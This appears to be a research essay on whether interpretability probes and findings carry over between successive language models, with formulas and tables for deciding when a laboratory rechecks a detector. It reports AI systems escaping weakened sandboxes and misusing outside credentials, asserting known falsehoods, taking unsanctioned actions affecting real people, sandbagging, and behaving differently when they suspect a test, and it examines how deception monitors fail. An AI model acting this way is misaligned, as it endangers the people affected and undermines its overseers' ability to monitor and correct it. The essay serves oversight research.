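This happened even though further training rotated the direction from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones by 17° to 35°. If rotation were the only loss and the two classes formed round clusters of equal size, a 30° rotation would leave the probe with $\cos 30°$, or 87%, of the separation between them. In the distilled models, the probes kept 88 to 98%. A probe responds only to movement along its own weight vector, so some of the rotation may have been in directions it ignores. Directions for properties unrelated to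 safety rotated by similar amounts.

Although AUROC stayed stable, the probes raised more false alarms in the distilled models. On a second set of prompts, the base models' probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. With the same threshold, they flagged 38 to 68% in the distilled models. The probes beat a text-only classifier by 15 to 20 points on prompts in the style of the training set, but by only 3 to 20 points on the second set. The probes that carried over were therefore partly responding to how dangerous a request sounds.

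Probes used without changes worked between base models and their successors but averaged 48.0 between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. We would expect this difference from inheritance, because a successor keeps roughly the same coordinates as its base model.

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) trained probes to predict how much each step of a model's moral reasoning draws on five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics. They then tested probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B on Qwen2.5-72B, and vice versa. They measured error with KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction.

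| Prediction | Error on Qwen | Error on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own probe | 0.137 | 0.123 |
| Average mix of theories at that step | 0.165 | 0.159 |
| Probe from the other model | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| Equal shares for all five theories | 0.189 | 0.199 |

Even in the best result from any of the models' 81 layers, the carried probes had 32.5% and 47.6% more error than the models' own probes, and they did worse than always predicting the average mix for that step. Huang and colleagues conclude that the representation of ethical theories is mostly specific to each model.

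The experiment as described can't support that conclusion, because it applies the probes directly, without a map or anchors. The two models have the same width, so the calculation runs, but their coordinates don't correspond. A probe for something that both models represent in the same way would probably fail this test too, much as the trivia probes did between Llama and Mistral. The models may still represent moral reasoning differently, but finding out would require translating the probes first.

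### What a successful map is evidence for

Researchers can fit a map for any property that both models represent linearly. For example, if both models distinguish French from English, a map fitted on text in both languages will carry a "French" direction from one model to the other. A successful transfer shows that the target contains corresponding information. More precisely, the derivation of the coverage score shows that the carried tool is on average identical to the one researchers would have built in the target when coverage is complete and the models correspond linearly on the prompts.

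Armstrong and colleagues used random directions as controls, which rules out that any direction would work. These controls don't measure how much of the correspondence comes from training, since untrained Transformers can also resemble each other closely. Transferring the same tools from an untrained model would provide a baseline. If a sentiment probe from an untrained network worked nearly as well, its success would mainly reflect properties of the text.

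The target may also contain the information without using it, as Usama and Chang found for information about correctness. A steering result is stronger evidence, because the carried direction changes what the target does. But the target's later layers produce that change, and they may use a different circuit from the source's, just as Pythia and Mamba use different circuits for induction. Armstrong and colleagues did not steer with the correctness and sentiment tools or try to carry over circuits or sparse autoencoder features.

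Their results make copied weights an unlikely explanation for the correspondence. When the map included prompts of the relevant kind, recovery was about as high across model families as within them. For ARC, it was 88% across families and 85% within them, and for TruthfulQA, it was 98% across and 99% within. But overlapping training data could still explain the correspondence, so the results don't distinguish convergence from copying.

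All five families are Transformers. Pythia and Mamba share some features, which gives some reason to expect simple directions to carry over to a state-space model too, but less reason to expect this of abstract ones such as truth or deception. A more demanding test would take a correctness direction from one Transformer and carry it to a recurrent model and a second Transformer, both trained on the same text, which differs from the first model's. A large gap in recovery would suggest that architecture affects the transfer, while low recovery in both would suggest that the difference in training data limits it.

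## Deciding what to recheck on a new model

A laboratory that has just trained a new model may have dozens of findings and tools from the old one, and it can do one of three things with each. It can reuse the finding or tool as it is after a spot check. It can refit it, keeping the hypothesis, the labelled examples and the method but locating the direction or component again in the new model. Or it can rediscover, starting from the new model's behaviour and treating the old finding as one hypothesis among several.

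### Four things to record

The first entry is the level of the claim, which should be the weakest that suffices for the planned use. For example, a team that only wants to know whether the new model can copy from its context doesn't need to know which layer does the copying.

What to recheck also depends on how the models are related, and release names are a poor guide to this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a probe fitted to one should read the same activations in the other. But Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a request about cybersecurity, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, so a probe fitted to Fable would be the wrong one for those answers.

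The third is the evidence that a constraint forces the finding, such as retraining experiments, independent origins or a failed search for alternative solutions. The fourth is the cost of being wrong. Let $p$ be the chance that the finding fails in the new model, $C$ the cost of relying on it anyway, and $K$ the cost of a recheck that would reveal the failure. The recheck is worthwhile when

$$pC>K$$

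If a recheck takes a week and the finding has only a 5% chance of failing on the new model, the recheck is still justified when a failure would waste more than 20 weeks of work. For a tool meant to catch dangerous behaviour, the loss from a failure, $C$, is so large that some recheck is nearly always worthwhile.

| Level claimed | Relation to the old model | Evidence of constraint | Cost of being wrong | Choice |
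|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Same weights | Not needed | Any | Reuse, but recheck the alarm threshold if the users differ |
| Any | Lightly fine-tuned from it | Not needed | Low | Reuse after a spot check |
| Any | Lightly fine-tuned from it | Not needed | High | Refit |
| Function | Trained separately | Strong | Low | Reuse the claim, refit any tool |
| Function | Trained separately | Strong | High | Refit and test the claim again |
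| Function | Trained separately | Weak | Any | Rediscover |
| Particular parts | Trained separately | Any | Any | Rediscover |

Heavy retraining, such as turning a next-token model into a diffusion model, can move a model from the second row to the last.

### Three cases

The verdicts below are judgements, and someone who weighs the evidence differently could reasonably reach others.

| | Induction circuit in a hybrid | Correctness probe on the same laboratory's next release | Deception probe on an unrelated model with much more reinforcement learning |
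|---|---|---|---|
| Level claimed | Function | A direction and a threshold | An internal signal that the model is deceiving |
| Relatedness | Attention layers and similar web text | Probably the same recipe, perhaps the same base | Similar web text |
| Evidence of constraint | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Cost of being wrong | Low | Moderate | High |
| Verdict | Reuse the claim, rediscover the parts | Refit | Rediscover |
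| Confidence | High | Fairly high | High that reuse is unsafe, low that a new search will succeed |

Researchers have found induction in Transformers, a small Mamba model and small diffusion models, so a capable hybrid probably has it too. A team can check for the behaviour in minutes by giving the hybrid random tokens followed by an exact repeat. To find the components responsible, the team should start with the attention layers, because the hybrids that Michalak and Abreu tested lost all retrieval without them. It should also patch every position, since Mamba stores the pair one token later than expected. If the developers made the hybrid from a Transformer and kept its retrieval heads, the locations of those heads in the original model are a sensible first guess.

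The correctness probe is worth refitting mainly because about 25 labelled questions can be enough to match a translated probe. If both releases have the same width, the team should also try the old probe unchanged. A score close to the refitted probe's would suggest that the new model still uses its predecessor's coordinates, so other tools may also work without changes. A score near chance would be a reason to treat the release as a separately trained model, even if its name suggests an update.

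Refitting should include choosing the layer and method again. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared several kinds of probe for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) in Llama-3.1-8B. The best layer and the best way of combining tokens depended on the behaviour and the data. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression gave better detectors and differences of means gave better steering directions. The reverse was true for sycophancy. The best layer for steering was sometimes well before the best layer for detection, so a team that uses a direction for both purposes has to check each separately. The study covered only one model, so it doesn't show how much these choices change between releases, but there is little reason to assume that the old settings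 remain the best.

The deception probe has the weakest case for reuse. Even within one model, a probe trained on role-play lies did badly on sandbagging, so a perfect translation to the new model could still fail. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for actions that score well, may also teach the new model to mislead people in situations that never arose in the old model's training. The team should therefore collect examples of deception from the new model, train a probe on them and compare the old probe with it. Until one of the probes passes a realistic test, the absence of an alarm is not evidence of honesty. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk of using interpretability for safety.

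### Tendencies set late in training

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way when the situation allows it, such as a tendency to use a password that someone left in a file. Models learn most of what they know about language from huge collections of text. Developers then shape much of their conduct through reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on example answers. Each laboratory has its own examples and rewards, and can change them between releases without changing the architecture or the text corpus.

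The task also constrains a model's disposition less. A capable model can easily use the password or leave it alone, so the argument that hard tasks have few solutions is no reason to expect two models to make the same choice. They may represent passwords and permissions similarly and still act differently.

Anthropic's sandbox tests show how large the differences can be. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and places something outside that would help them finish. Pogorelec reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, so the rates for two releases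 with nearly the same name differed by a factor of more than 12.

The pattern is the same in a stricter count that includes only use without reasonable authorisation. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the test, puts this figure at 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and 0.6 to 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models.

Related dispositions don't necessarily change together. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that the newest models still reached outside the sandbox in 21 to 32% of scenarios, though they rarely misused what they found. Mythos 5.1 misused outside resources half as often as Mythos 5, but Anthropic found that it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. According to its system card, the safety report published with the model, it more often followed instructions to assert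 things it knew to be false. A laboratory that had rechecked only the sandbox behaviour would have seen the improvement and missed the problem with honesty.

These figures measure behaviour, not internal mechanism. Mythos 5.2 may represent the limits of its permissions differently from Mythos 5, or it may represent them the same way but give them more weight when it acts. In the second case, a probe for "this is off limits" could work equally well on both models. The cause of the improvement is not settled, although 杨 reports that Anthropic's researchers think training on examples and environments that involve boundaries may have contributed.

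The newer model may also behave better partly because it recognises the test. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic thinks makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) mainly criticises the Mythos 5.2 system card for offering little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

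A model's behavior depends on its instructions as well as its weights, so a recheck of a disposition should use the instructions the model will have in deployment. According to 杨, when the system prompt described the sandbox, stated its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, attempts to reach outside it fell by 68 to 96%.

### How many cases a recheck needs

Suppose a detector misses a fraction $m$ of the cases in which the behaviour really occurs. The chance that it catches all of $n$ independent cases is $(1-m)^n$. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below $m$, a laboratory needs enough cases to make this chance at most 5%:

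$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-m)}$$

For a miss rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the laboratory needs 59 cases. For 1%, it needs 299. Each miss increases the number of cases needed.

| Misses observed | Cases needed to bound the miss rate below 5% | Cases needed to bound it below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

Only actual positives count towards these numbers, so a test with 1,000 conversations and 20 lies has 20 cases. The laboratory also has to fix the alarm threshold and the number of cases in advance, because a team that keeps adding cases until the detector passes will be overconfident.

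Variants of one scenario aren't independent either, so the formula for related models applies here too. With a correlation of 0.5 between variants of the same scenario, 60 cases made up of five variants each of 12 scenarios carry about as much information as 20 independent cases. Catching all 60 would only bound the miss rate below about 14%.

False alarms need their own test, but harmless examples are easy to collect. If the detector flags none of 2,995 independent harmless cases, its false-alarm rate is below 0.1% at the same confidence. A rate that low can matter because, if one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 100 false alarms for each real case.

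### Finding cases that resemble deployment

The bound applies only to the kind of case tested. A detector that catches 299 of 299 scripted lies could miss most of the lies a model tells on its own initiative.

An apparently small difference, such as prompt length, can make a probe fail. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google's probes for harmful cybersecurity requests failed on long prompts when trained on short ones. Averaging explains part of this. Suppose a probe averages its score over all tokens and raises an alarm above 1. If ten suspicious tokens score 5 each and the rest score 0, the average is 2.5 in a prompt of 20 tokens but 0.05 in a prompt of 1,000, so the probe misses them in the longer prompt. Kramár and colleagues got better results on long prompts by having the probe take the highest score instead of an average.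 A test on short prompts would not have shown that this change was needed.

Even the examples used to train deception probes differ from real deception. Bajwa and Poesio trained the probe on 306 true facts, each preceded by an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. They cut off the last five words of each fact, so the assistant had not yet said anything false. The probe learns from the difference between the two instructions, which is supposed to reflect an intention to deceive.

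They also tested the probes on two other datasets. AI Liar has 27 scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive version. The two versions contain the same question and answer and differ only in the background information. Roleplaying has 371 scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie, each with an honest and a deceptive answer. Both datasets are better tests than more facts with the same instructions, but someone still set up the lies in them.

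Unscripted misconduct is much scarcer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Siren, which has more than 1,700 scenarios, is another possible source. At misuse rates of 0.6 to 1.6%, one pass through them would yield about 10 to 27 cases from a recent model, compared with about 440 from Mythos 5. A detector is therefore harder to validate on a better-behaved model, and cases from the old model can't make up the shortfall, because a probe has to read the new model's activations.

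| Source of cases | Positive cases | Upper bound on the miss rate if the detector catches all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned runs in the UK test | 9 | 28% |
| Misuse by a recent Claude model in Siren | about 10 to 27 | 26% to 10.5% |
| AI Liar | 27 | 10.5% |
| Roleplaying | 371 | 0.8% |

The largest set gives the tightest bound but consists of prepared role-play. The first two sets contain actions the models chose themselves, but some of those actions may not involve deception. The bounds also hold only if the cases are independent, which is doubtful for nine runs of one challenge or for scenarios built around 26 sandboxes.

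Searching ordinary use for examples would take a lot of work. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported one group of unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At that rate, a laboratory would have to go through more than 590,000 completions to collect 59 examples, and deception is slow to label. The laboratory couldn't use the detector under test to find the examples, because it would never see the cases that the detector missed.

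A laboratory can still test a detector on several imperfect sources, such as instructed lies, role-play and past incidents. It should report the results separately, because in a pooled score 371 easy cases would hide failures on nine realistic ones. The test set also needs harmless cases that look like the behaviour. In the sycophancy data that Bajwa and Poesio used, 29% of the candid replies agreed with a user who was right, so a probe that had only learned to detect agreement would wrongly flag them.

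### What laboratories do in 2026

Google's published method trains a probe on activations from the model it will monitor. Kramár and colleagues trained their probe on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using labelled prompts, and their findings informed the probes Google now uses in its products. Applying the method to a release with new weights would mean recording new activations and retraining the probe, though this is an inference from the method and not a reported policy for every release.

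Their testing procedure would also suit a recheck. They used separate prompts for the training, validation and test sets, and every test set differed in kind from the data used for training and for choosing the threshold. Long prompts, known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and automatically generated attacks appeared only in the test sets. They left long prompts out of training partly because including them raised the training cost more than tenfold. Their probes did not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them, and a bound from a fixed set of cases doesn't cover such attackers either.

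Google's researchers also used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the prompts the probe was uncertain about. Sending it about 8% of prompts gave fewer errors than using the probe alone. Because a language model used this way reads text instead of activations, a laboratory could keep using it while refitting the probe for a new release. The language model would be less useful against deception that leaves no trace in the text.

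Anthropic repeats its behavioural tests. O'Rahilly and Kaviani write that the company now runs Siren on new Claude models before deployment. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, lists separate parts on sandbox escapes and on the model's internals. It describes the alignment risk assessment as an update to the previous one. Anthropic thus seems to keep its general argument about risk but measure each release again.

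It also applies interpretability tools to successive releases. According to cheema, an investigator with these tools reviews transcripts of test conversations, and a judge model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the tools connected an internal state to something the model did. For awareness of being tested, 43% of transcripts reached that score for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

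We can't tell from these percentages whether Anthropic refitted the tools for each model. The rise from 35% to 43% between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 could therefore mean that the newer model more often acts on the belief that it is being tested, or that the tools detect this belief more reliably in the newer model. Anthropic could distinguish these explanations by telling both models, in the same set of conversations, that they are being tested, and publishing how often the tools detect the belief in each.
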